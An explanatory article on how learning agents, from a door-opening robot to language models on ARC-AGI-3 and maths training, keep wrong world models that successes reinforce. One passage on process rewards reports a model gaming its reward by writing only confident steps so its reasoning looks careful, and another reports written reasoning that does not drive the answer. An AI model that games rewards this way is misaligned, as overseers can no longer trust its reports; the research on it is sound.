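# How learning systems can retain wrong world models that successful outcomes reinforce

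## How an agent can succeed with a wrong model of its world

A learning system can reach its goals while it is mistaken about how its surroundings work. If its only feedback is that it succeeded, it has no reason to doubt the mistaken belief and may come to trust it more. Economists have studied this in firms and markets, psychologists in animals and people, and computer scientists in programs that learn by trial and error. The problem matters more in practice now that companies run language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) as agents that click, type and write code on their own. Such an agent can complete a task, record a wrong explanation of why its approach worked, and act on that explanation the next day.

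### A robot at a door

An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *environment* consists of those surroundings and the rules by which they respond. The agent's *policy* determines what it does next, given what it has observed so far. An *outcome signal* is feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, but not on why. A *world model* is what the agent believes, explicitly or implicitly, about how the environment responds to its actions. When the agent is a machine, "believes" is shorthand for saying that something in the machine amounts to an expectation and that its choices depend on it.

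Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building with an automatic door between the mail room and the lifts. On its first trip, it rolls up to the door and beeps, and the door opens. The robot concludes that the beep opened the door, but a motion sensor above the frame opens it for anything that comes within two metres. From then on, the robot beeps at the door and drives through, and each time the dispatch computer logs a delivery, which serves as the outcome signal. Because the policy works very well, a supervisor reading the log would never discover that the world model is wrong.

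How bad this is depends on what else the robot is able to believe, and on what it has to decide.

Take a robot that has the right answer among its hypotheses. It considers that the beep opens the door, or that a sensor does, and it starts out favouring the beep by 4 to 1. Both hypotheses predict that the door will open 98 times in 100 when the robot rolls up and beeps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two predictions:

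new odds = old odds × P(observation | beep) / P(observation | sensor)

Here the ratio is 0.98/0.98, which is 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a thousand deliveries. Those deliveries don't test whether the beep matters, but one silent approach would. If the beep hypothesis gives the door a 2 per cent chance of opening unprompted, and the door opens, the odds fall to 4 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.08, and the robot's confidence in the beep drops from 80 per cent to under 8 per cent. After the same thousand deliveries, a cruder learner that adds a point to the beep's score whenever a door opens after a beep would be close to certain that the beep opens doors.

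Now suppose the robot's designers thought only about sound, so it can consider just three hypotheses: any beep opens the door, only a long beep does, or only a high beep does. It tries short beeps and low beeps, the door opens every time, and it becomes almost sure that any beep will work. Seeing the door open when it approaches silently would not correct this belief. If all three hypotheses give an unprompted opening the same 2 per cent chance, the odds between them stay the same, and the robot treats the opening as a fluke. A set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one is a *misspecified model*, and the robot cannot reach the truth by updating within it.

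An error can also have no effect on what an agent does. Suppose the building's rules require every robot to beep at every door to warn people on the other side. A robot that believes the beep opens the door then behaves the same way as one that knows a sensor opens it. The error is harmless because of what the job requires, whether or not the robot could ever learn the truth. But if the speaker breaks, the robot that trusts the beep will turn around and report the route as blocked, while the other will drive straight through.

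### Explicit and implicit models

The robot's belief might be stored in a file as a readable line, "if beep, then door opens." A world model written out this way is explicit, and it can be much longer than one line. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) sets out the complete rules of a puzzle game in which twenty coloured tiles form a closed belt. Clicking an arrow moves every tile one place along, and the player wins when a yellow tile is in a marked slot. Each rule is written as a short Python program that checks whether the board after a click matches the rule's prediction, and as a definition in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Because clicks move tiles but never recolour them, Lean can establish that a board whose only yellow tile has been repainted is unwinnable. The proof is about the model, so if the rule about clicks were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but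 its conclusion could be false of the game.

Explicit models can be less formal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then keep confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in ordinary files.

An implicit model has no such line to read. If the robot runs on a neural network that learned from thousands of doors, its expectations are spread across the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An observer sees only the robot's habit of beeping before doors. Whether the network "believes" in the beep depends on what it would do when a beep and an approach don't occur together, for instance when the speaker is switched off. People have implicit models too. For example, a commuter may always jiggle the key before turning it and never have asked whether the jiggle helps.

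A language model agent has both kinds. Much of what it expects is stored in its weights, and some of it appears in the reasoning text that many models write before they act. Reading that text can help explain why an agent succeeded, but the text is not guaranteed to match whatever in the network produced the action.

### The ka59 case

A well-documented example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, announced it on 25 March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, reviews 160 replays by two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

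*Tycho* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes its world model as a program, describes one of the games, ka59, in which the player places coloured pieces into matching sockets. Opus 4.7 cleared level 1 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleports the active character. The click probably switches control to the other character, since ARC Prize says a correct reading of the game includes "a switchable second character". If so, the mistake is understandable, because after the click the piece that responds to the controls is in a different place, roughly as it would be after a teleport.

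Level 1 was forgiving enough that the difference didn't matter. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus's theory became "click each target to fill it". Opus never recovered and scored 2.04 per cent on the game.

ARC Prize identifies three failures that recurred across the replays and classifies this run as the one in which a model solves a level without learning the game. In the most common failure, a model correctly noticed an action's immediate effect but never built a rule from it. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. In the remaining failure, a model mistook the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, played ls20, which is based on combinations of keys, as if it were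 Breakout.

The two models also went wrong differently. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and identified the right objects in ka59, but it kept reopening the question and never committed to a plan. Opus's habit is the one that produces a successful agent with a wrong model, because an agent that never settles on a theory has little to carry into the next level.

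The reviewers downloaded the logs and reasoning text of every public run by the two models and wrote a winning strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. They had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, looked for patterns across games, and had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning text in its standard runs, so the reviewers ran it again in a mode designed to draw out explanations, which makes the comparison between the two models slightly less even.

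The claim that Opus held a false theory in ka59 is fairly secure. It rests on what Opus wrote while playing, which can mislead, but Opus also clicked on targets to fill them, as a player with that theory would. The claim that winning level 1 strengthened Opus's belief in the theory is less secure. It comes from a single run, and the review did not include a rerun that gave Opus the right theory after level 1 to see whether it did better on level 2. Level 2 may have been too hard for Opus even with the right theory.

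Another Opus run lends that suspicion some support. In the game ar25, Opus understood by step 4 that movements were mirrored, cleared level 1 with that understanding, and discovered in level 2 that the mirror's axis could move. It still went on to invent rules about punching holes. ARC Prize treats ka59 and ar25 as the same pattern, in which an early win hides a missing or distorted idea. That description fits ka59 well, but it fits ar25 less well because Opus had the right idea there and failed anyway.

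A model with a wrong theory of what a click does may also have partly misread the picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The text versions could not reproduce all of the spatial logic, so they were not quite the same games, but the result leaves this explanation open.

Opus's weights did not change between level 1 and level 2, so any effect of success on its false theory came through the text the model was working from.

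### How the scores have moved since

The ka59 run dates from the spring of 2026 and does not show what AI can do now. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the benchmark, states that people can solve all of the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at launch, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50 per cent. In the May review, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. The benchmark grades efficiency against the number of actions people need, so a model can clear a level and still score close to zero.

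By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous for a model so strong elsewhere. The test setup partly explains the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning between turns and condensing long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test.

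Scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning state. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that ARC Prize had confirmed a score of 100 per cent for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That score also depends on the adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), citing results ARC Prize released on 4 December, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent.

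ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) reproduces a fragment, "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the position of a part. Marcus, who has long advocated such models, was delighted, but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. Later levels can build on earlier ones, so a wrong model that works on one level is less likely to work on six. In the game tr87, for example, *Tycho* notes that level 6 combines mechanics that levels 4 and 5 introduced separately. Most working environments don't reliably provide a later test that would expose the error, and the mechanism documented in ka59 does not depend on the model being weak.

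### What an outcome signal grades

Leaving chance aside, an outcome signal depends on what the agent did and on how the environment works. Write *a* for the actions, *e* for the environment and *r* for the signal:

r = f(a, e)

The agent's belief does not appear in the formula. It can affect *r* only through the actions the agent chooses, so any two beliefs that lead to the same actions produce the same signal, however different they are. A robot that thinks its beep opens the door has the same delivery log as one that knows the sensor opens it but beeps because the rules require it. When the sensor is dead, the door stays closed and even the robot with the right belief gets a failure.

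## What reward reinforces when the reasoning behind a success is wrong

A success can strengthen a wrong belief or leave it unchanged, depending on how the agent learns. An agent can learn from a delivery log by using Bayes' rule or by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The two methods respond to different features of the log.

Under Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the success probabilities they predicted, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. For the robot at the office door this ratio was 1, so successful deliveries left the odds unchanged. When the predictions differ, a single success can count as evidence for the wrong model. Suppose another door has a worn sensor and opens on only 6 approaches in 10. The sensor model predicts this rate correctly, while the beep model predicts 9 in 10.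 Each opening multiplies the odds on the beep model by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure to open divides them by 4. After six openings and four failures, the odds on the beep model are less than a twentieth of what they were. A model that overestimates the success rate gains from each success but loses more from the failures, provided the learner counts both.

### The reinforcement update

The robot now has a controller that picks one of the two models at the start of each trip and acts on it. It picks the wrong model with probability p. Trips succeed at rate r_W when the robot uses the wrong model and r_R when it uses the right one. Both are actual delivery success rates, regardless of what the models predict.

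Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, store such a preference as a *logit*, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. After each trip the algorithm changes z by the reward multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of the choice it made. That slope is 1 − p if it chose the wrong model and −p if it chose the right one. With a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, the average change is

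p × r_W × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × r_R × (−p) = p(1 − p)(r_W − r_R)

When the system learns only from reward, the models' predictions no longer affect what it learns. In the Bayesian calculation, one silent approach to a door that opened anyway nearly ruled out the idea that the beep opens doors. With reward, the same event counts only as one more delivery.

If the two models succeed equally often, the average change in z is zero. Their success rates differ only when the error makes deliveries fail. Suppose the speaker fails on one trip in twenty, and on those trips a robot using the beep model turns back. The wrong model's success rate is then about 0.05 lower than the right model's, so the average update favours the right model. At p = 0.5 the average change in z is −0.0125. At p = 0.99 it is about −0.0005, which is 25 times smaller. If every update equalled its average and the step size were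 1, p would take about 270 trips to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and about 2,160 to fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same expression while studying a different problem, how mistakes by the program that grades a language model's answers affect training. They analysed GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method that samples several answers to one question and scores each against the group's average. They assumed that the grader passes good answers at one rate and bad answers at another, and found that the difference between the rates determines which answers the model learns to give. If good answers pass more often, bad ones eventually disappear, and if bad answers pass more often, they replace the good ones. If the rates are equal, the mix doesn't change on average. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter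 model to write Python while corrupting its rewards by set amounts. As predicted, accuracy rose when good answers passed more often and fell when bad answers did.

The same mathematics describes a robot whose wrong model "passes" at rate r_W. It is somewhat reassuring, because any steady gap in favour of the right model should eventually remove the wrong one, though a smaller gap takes longer. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". But the removal can be very slow. Their equation tracks the probability p instead of the logit, which squares the factor p(1 − p), so learning is about 640 times slower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, before a further adjustment for the spread of rewards. The right model must also have some probability at the start, because reward cannot strengthen something the agent never does.

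### How chance can pick the winner

The preference can still move even though its average change is zero. At p = 0.5, a success with the wrong model raises z by 0.5 and a success with the right model lowers it by 0.5. Over a few dozen trips, one model will get more of the successes by chance. If the preference reaches p = 0.99, the robot uses the right model on only one trip in a hundred, and each success with the wrong model moves z by only 0.01, so the preference tends to stay there for a long time. This is similar to genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit variants spreads through a small population by chance.

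*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies this process in language models. If several solutions to a problem all earn full reward, a model that always gives the same one scores as well on the training objective as a model that uses them all equally. The paper includes a test case with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability. Starting from equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be over-represented in the first samples, until that output had nearly all the probability.

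Researchers disagree about how much luck determines which correct solution a model comes to favor. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct solutions on average, but leaves them open to random drift. It also finds that whichever solution leads early takes over completely under STaR, an older method that retrains a model on its own correct answers. Lochab and colleagues find that the leader gains on average under GRPO as well. The difference seems to come from how each analysis converts a reward into a change in probability. Lochab and colleagues' result is easy to reproduce with ordinary logits when there is also a third option that fails.

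Suppose the robot uses the beep model on 60 per cent of trips and the sensor model on 30 per cent, and on the other 10 per cent waits for someone to open the door, which never works. Each option's logit changes on average by its probability times the difference between its own success rate and the overall rate. If both models always succeed, the overall rate is 0.9, so the beep model's logit rises by 0.06 and the sensor model's by 0.03. Both models take probability from waiting, but the beep model gains more because the robot uses it more. Even if the beep model succeeds on only 95 per cent of its trips, the increases are 0.048 and 0.039, so the wrong model's logit still rises more. Once waiting has become rare enough, the sensor model's logit starts to gain on the beep model's, but by then the robot may have reached the region where correction is slow.

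Training in batches makes recovery harder. With eight samples per question, a solution with a 1 per cent probability appears in fewer than 8 per cent of batches, and a solution that does not appear earns no credit. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the correct solutions towards equal probability. On three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the penalty raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, by up to 10 percentage points on a set of competition problems from 2024. A penalty like this would keep the sensor model in use, but it would also keep the beep in use.

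An algorithm can also settle on the worse option when the gap is large. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) considers a choice between two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. Natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps than plain policy gradient, has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) traces such failures to how quickly an algorithm commits to an action it keeps sampling. Plain policy gradient commits slowly enough that it almost surely reaches the best action eventually, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends that guarantee to any constant step size. Like the result of Rad and colleagues, the guarantee concerns the very long run.

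### Pigeons fed by a clock

B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes an experiment in which the gap between r_W and r_R is exactly zero. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach for 5 seconds every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

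Skinner attributed the habits to accidental reinforcement. A bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it does it more, which makes it more likely to be doing it when the food next arrives. Intervals of 15 seconds worked much better than intervals of a minute, as he expected, because a long wait leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions. Established habits could be very persistent. After Skinner turned off the clock, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the clock, the hopping came back. After he extinguished it again and restarted the clock, the bird began walking about the cage instead.

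That is close to the random drift of the previous calculation, with an arbitrary winner each time. But later experimenters who watched more closely found that the behaviour was less arbitrary. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had an observer record what each bird did in every second between feedings. They fed four pigeons regardless of behaviour, every 12 seconds in one condition and at varying intervals averaging about 8 seconds in the other, over dozens of daily sessions. The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped or moved along the wall, in ways that differed from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, all four eventually came to peck at the wall around the hopper.

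Skinner's account does not easily explain how pecking took over. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly had their heads in the hopper opening when food came, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behaviour. Instead it disappeared abruptly, in one bird between the seventh and eighth sessions, and pecking replaced it at almost full strength. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that predictable food brings out food-related behaviour in pigeons, and that reinforcement selects among behaviours that other causes produce. They did not think this explained every case, since one bird kept its head in the hopper as its final behaviour until they changed the schedule.

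In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested four pigeons at Skinner's 15-second interval and saw no wall-pecking in their first experiment. The birds bobbed, stepped and bumped against the hopper wall, all in nearly the same way and from the first two days. This uniformity is strong evidence against accidental reinforcement as the main cause. When the experimenters moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. Skinner still wrote in *Upon Further Reflection*, "I am quite sure of my original observation", and said he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration.

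The later experiments do not rule out Skinner's feedback loop, but they make it a poor explanation of what most of these pigeons did. They also show how much the effect of reward depends on what the learner was already inclined to do. *Spurious Rewards*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports a similar dependence in language models. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards are equally likely for every approach, so the simple formula predicts no average change. But GRPO also limits the size of each update, which biases training towards what the model already does often. Before training, the model wrote 65 per cent of its solutions in the style of computer code, a habit that went with better answers for this model.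 Random rewards raised that share to over 90 per cent. They often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked a similarly useful habit to reinforce.

### Right answers from unsound mathematics

The largest body of evidence on how reward affects the reasoning behind a success comes from training language models on mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and the reward depends only on whether they match. A *flawed success* here is a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning.

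A reward that depends only on the result can reinforce both flawed mathematical reasoning and a wrong world model. The two are only analogous, because a world model describes how an environment responds to actions, and an equation doesn't respond to them. An agent in an environment also makes observations that can contradict its model midway through a task, so the rates below don't estimate how often agents succeed with wrong world models.

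Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They had three models solve mathematics problems, then used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to check the solutions with correct answers for logically invalid steps. Qwen3-32B found such steps in 20 to 40 per cent of those solutions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answer correctness alone. Its accuracy improved steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 per cent.

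Rewarding flawed successes, in which a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, sped up early training but held back later progress. Ding and colleagues found that these successes were most common on problems the model rarely solved. A model that cannot yet produce a sound solution can still learn something from a shortcut that reaches the right answer. To test whether this benefit lasts, the researchers repeated the training but treated flawed successes as failures. The model improved more slowly at first than in the original run, but later did clearly better on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

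In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), four annotators with training in advanced mathematics examined 680 solutions by a small model, four for each of 170 problems. The most common flaw in solutions that reached the right answer, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the model generalised from a few examples to a rule that happened to be true, and in 18 it assumed something unproved that happened to hold. In 15 the error had no effect on the answer.

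The remaining 21 were "Miracle Steps", where the correct expression follows confused or failed work that does not lead to it. The authors suspected that the model had memorised the answer, so they made it answer without any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83 per cent of the Miracle Step cases and 63 per cent of the other flawed successes. This is consistent with memorisation, but the authors caution that it is only a correlation and that they could not inspect all the model's training data.

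Stronger models of the time also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered them correctly. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed for 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's for 12 of 25. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were chosen, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

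### Whether the model uses what it writes

These counts are all based on the text a model writes, which may have little to do with how it got the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at ICML. For their first measure, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, forced the model to answer there, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer differed from its probability with the full text. A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to write. For the second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning is sufficient on its own.

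Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers. The causal importance of the reasoning fell in 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell in 17. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a loose restatement of the task. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures were low after training, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, scoring 5 points higher on average. Where either measure was high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

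This makes studies of flawed successes harder to interpret. If a model ignored its written reasoning, a bad step there did not cause its answer, and sound reasoning may accompany an answer that came from a shortcut. In both cases, the reward strengthened whatever computation produced the answer, along with the habit of writing that kind of text. Yu and colleagues used small models on puzzles that often didn't need written reasoning, so their result is weaker evidence about problems too hard to solve without it.

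### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO raises the probability of sound reasoning on average under two conditions, even though the reward is based only on the answer. The first is that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to lead to a correct answer. The second is that each group contains enough answers, including both correct and incorrect ones. They call the first condition the Logic Prior because they think a model learns enough knowledge and logic before this stage of training for it to hold.

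This agrees with the formula for the robot. With α in place of r_R and β in place of r_W, the condition means that the gap favours the right model. The dispute is therefore about how large the gap is in practice and whether it lasts.

As evidence that it is often large enough, Wen and colleagues compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B before and after such training. When only final answers count, the untrained model catches up if both get enough attempts, so other researchers had argued that training only makes existing abilities easier to draw out. Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be sound, using another language model as judge and checking some cases by hand. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead at up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's solutions, and the copy nearly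 matched the trained model's accuracy. The trained model's advantage was less clear on easier tests, and it had none on a test with many physics problems.

The gap in success rates between sound and unsound reasoning can close before the flaws are gone. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share of sound reasoning among those correct answers was about 0.7. Suppose 99 of 100 answers to a question are correct and 30 of those 99 have flawed reasoning. Even if the one failure was also unsound, unsound reasoning succeeded 30 times out of 31, so β is about 0.97 and there is almost no difference in success for reward to act on. Once every answer in a group is correct, GRPO makes no update. The median flawed share, about 30 per cent, is close to what Ding and colleagues found, though both figures rely on a language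 model as judge, which may have marked some sound reasoning as flawed.

What reward reinforces therefore depends heavily on how easily an agent can be right by accident. The mathematics problems in this training had whole-number answers, which a model can guess. Wen and colleagues consider code safer because a grader runs it. Rad and colleagues are less confident, since the tests cover few unusual cases and language models increasingly write those tests. For an agent with a wrong world model, the Logic Prior requires training tasks that make the wrong model fail more often than the right one. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 with a false theory of what a click does, so reward from many levels like that would barely favour the correct theory. Reward from levels like the second would favour the correct theory strongly, if the agent ever tried it.

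### Rewarding the steps

If a reward for results cannot separate sound from unsound reasoning, trainers can reward the reasoning itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step led to that answer. Process rewards score the steps, so they are more informative, but they take more resources to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if they are badly specified.

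*FAPO* makes a small change to the outcome reward. A success with sound reasoning earns 1, one with flawed reasoning 0 and a failure −1. Because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, the 0 encourages flawed successes early in training and discourages them once sound successes outnumber failures. In a group of ten with two sound successes, two flawed ones and six failures, the average is −0.4, so a flawed success is better than average and the model learns to produce more of them. With six sound successes, two flawed ones and two failures, the average is +0.4 and the model learns to produce fewer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to find errors checks the reasoning, which lengthens training by less than 20 per cent. Ding and colleagues report fewer flawed successes and higher scores on mathematics and general science questions.

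Another reward was the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only high-confidence steps and leave out the difficult ones, which made its reasoning look careful. After some early gains, its progress stalled.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses a marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small model learns to apply the schemes and scores whole solutions from 0 to 10. When trained on answers alone, the model being trained produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts on 26.7 per cent of 2024 AIME problems. When trained on the rubric scores, it did so on 62.6 per cent. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the paper attributes to longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes.

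Gemini also judged the results, so it could have favoured a model trained on its own marking schemes. A comparison with human verdicts on 859 solutions found no such preference. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 flawed solutions but wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones, so its counts of flaws are probably too high. The method also needs a model that can already solve the problems well enough to write the marking scheme, and the scoring model stays fixed while the model it trains keeps changing.

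Better text helps little if the model ignores it, so Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward, one at a time. Raising either generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. They also showed the model worked examples before the reinforcement stage. On eight kinds of puzzle where both measures had been near zero, 64 examples from a stronger model raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of training, and accuracy also rose. Neither remedy guarantees that the reasoning is true, because a model can rely fully on a clearly written false premise, as a robot does when it waits for its own beep.

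## Errors that survive because the agent stops testing them

A delivery robot that believes its beeping opens a door, but also considers that a sensor might, could correct itself by approaching once without beeping. But the door opens when it beeps, so the robot keeps beeping and never gets the evidence that it doesn't need to.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In economics, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes this situation in games. Each player responds as well as possible to what it expects the others to do, and those expectations are correct about everything that actually happens. The players may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and they can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts their expectations.

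For a single agent, the environment takes the place of the other players. A policy π and a belief b form a self-confirming equilibrium if π is the best policy for an agent that believes b, and if b correctly predicts what the agent observes while it follows π:

P(observations | b, π) = P(observations | truth, π)

A belief that meets this second condition is a *self-confirming belief*. The condition does not restrict what b predicts about any other policy. For example, a robot that always beeps is right about how often the door opens when it beeps, but wrong about how often it would open if the robot approached silently. This is a *steady state*, because always beeping never gives the robot a reason to change its belief, and while it holds that belief it has no reason to stop beeping.

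Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, specify when this cannot happen. The agent's hypotheses must include the true one, and only one prediction about the consequences of its actions may fit what it observes. The robot meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the beep and the sensor explain its log equally well. (If the true hypothesis is missing, an agent can stay wrong even while it keeps experimenting.)

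In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) apply the idea to governments and call false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions". In this sense, the term fits the robot better than it fits most of Skinner's pigeons.

### A safe option and a better one

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two options. The safe one pays 1 point with a probability of 0.5, and the agent knows this. The other pays 1 point with a probability of 0.7, but the agent starts out treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures with the uncertain option, Bayes' rule gives it an estimated success rate of

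(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The agent picks the option with the higher estimate and takes the uncertain one when they tie. The estimates tie at the start, so it tries the uncertain option. Once failures outnumber successes, that option's estimate drops below 0.5 and the agent switches to the safe option. It never switches back, because the safe option's outcomes don't change its estimate of the uncertain one.

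Let x be the probability that failures ever get ahead by one. With probability 0.3 the first try fails and the agent quits at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and failures must then gain one to draw level and another to get ahead. Each of those gains has probability x, so

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. Successes are more common than failures here, so some agents never have more failures than successes, and the smaller solution is the right one. About 43 per cent of agents therefore abandon the better option for good, and 70 per cent of those leave after a single failure, with an estimate of 1/3.

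A quitter then earns 0.5 points per turn when it could earn 0.7, so it misses out on about 200 points over a thousand turns. Its forecasts of its earnings are accurate throughout. Those earnings don't make it any surer that the other option is bad, but its estimate of that option stays wrong, at 1/3, because it has stopped collecting evidence about it.

If the uncertain option gives a reward with a probability of only 0.3, the equation becomes x = 0.7 + 0.3x², whose solutions are 1 and 7/3. A probability can't exceed 1, so every agent eventually quits, which is the correct choice here. Quitting takes 2.5 tries on average, and the agent gives up half a point in total. Agents that are too optimistic about an action find out by trying it, but agents that are too pessimistic can stay wrong indefinitely because they avoid it.

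### Why a patient learner also stops

That agent considered only its next payoff. An agent that also valued what it might learn from each try would give up less easily, but it can still give up on the better option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a shop choosing between two prices to a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. He proved that even a shop following the best possible policy may settle permanently on the less profitable price, a result economists call incomplete learning.

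Suppose the agent in the two-option example has a discount factor of 0.99, so that a point next turn is worth 0.99 points now and all its future turns together are worth 99 present ones. If the uncertain option has failed four times in a row, the agent estimates its chance of success at 1/6. It therefore expects another try to earn about 0.33 points less than the other option (1/2 − 1/6).

The agent could learn at most the option's exact success rate from that try. After four failures, the probability that this rate is above 0.5 is 1/32, and if it is above, it exceeds 0.5 by 1/12 on average. Knowing the rate would therefore be worth 1/32 × 1/12, or 1/384 of a point per turn. Over the agent's whole future that comes to about 0.26 points, which is less than the agent expects to lose by trying. An optimal agent will have stopped trying the option by this point, if not before.

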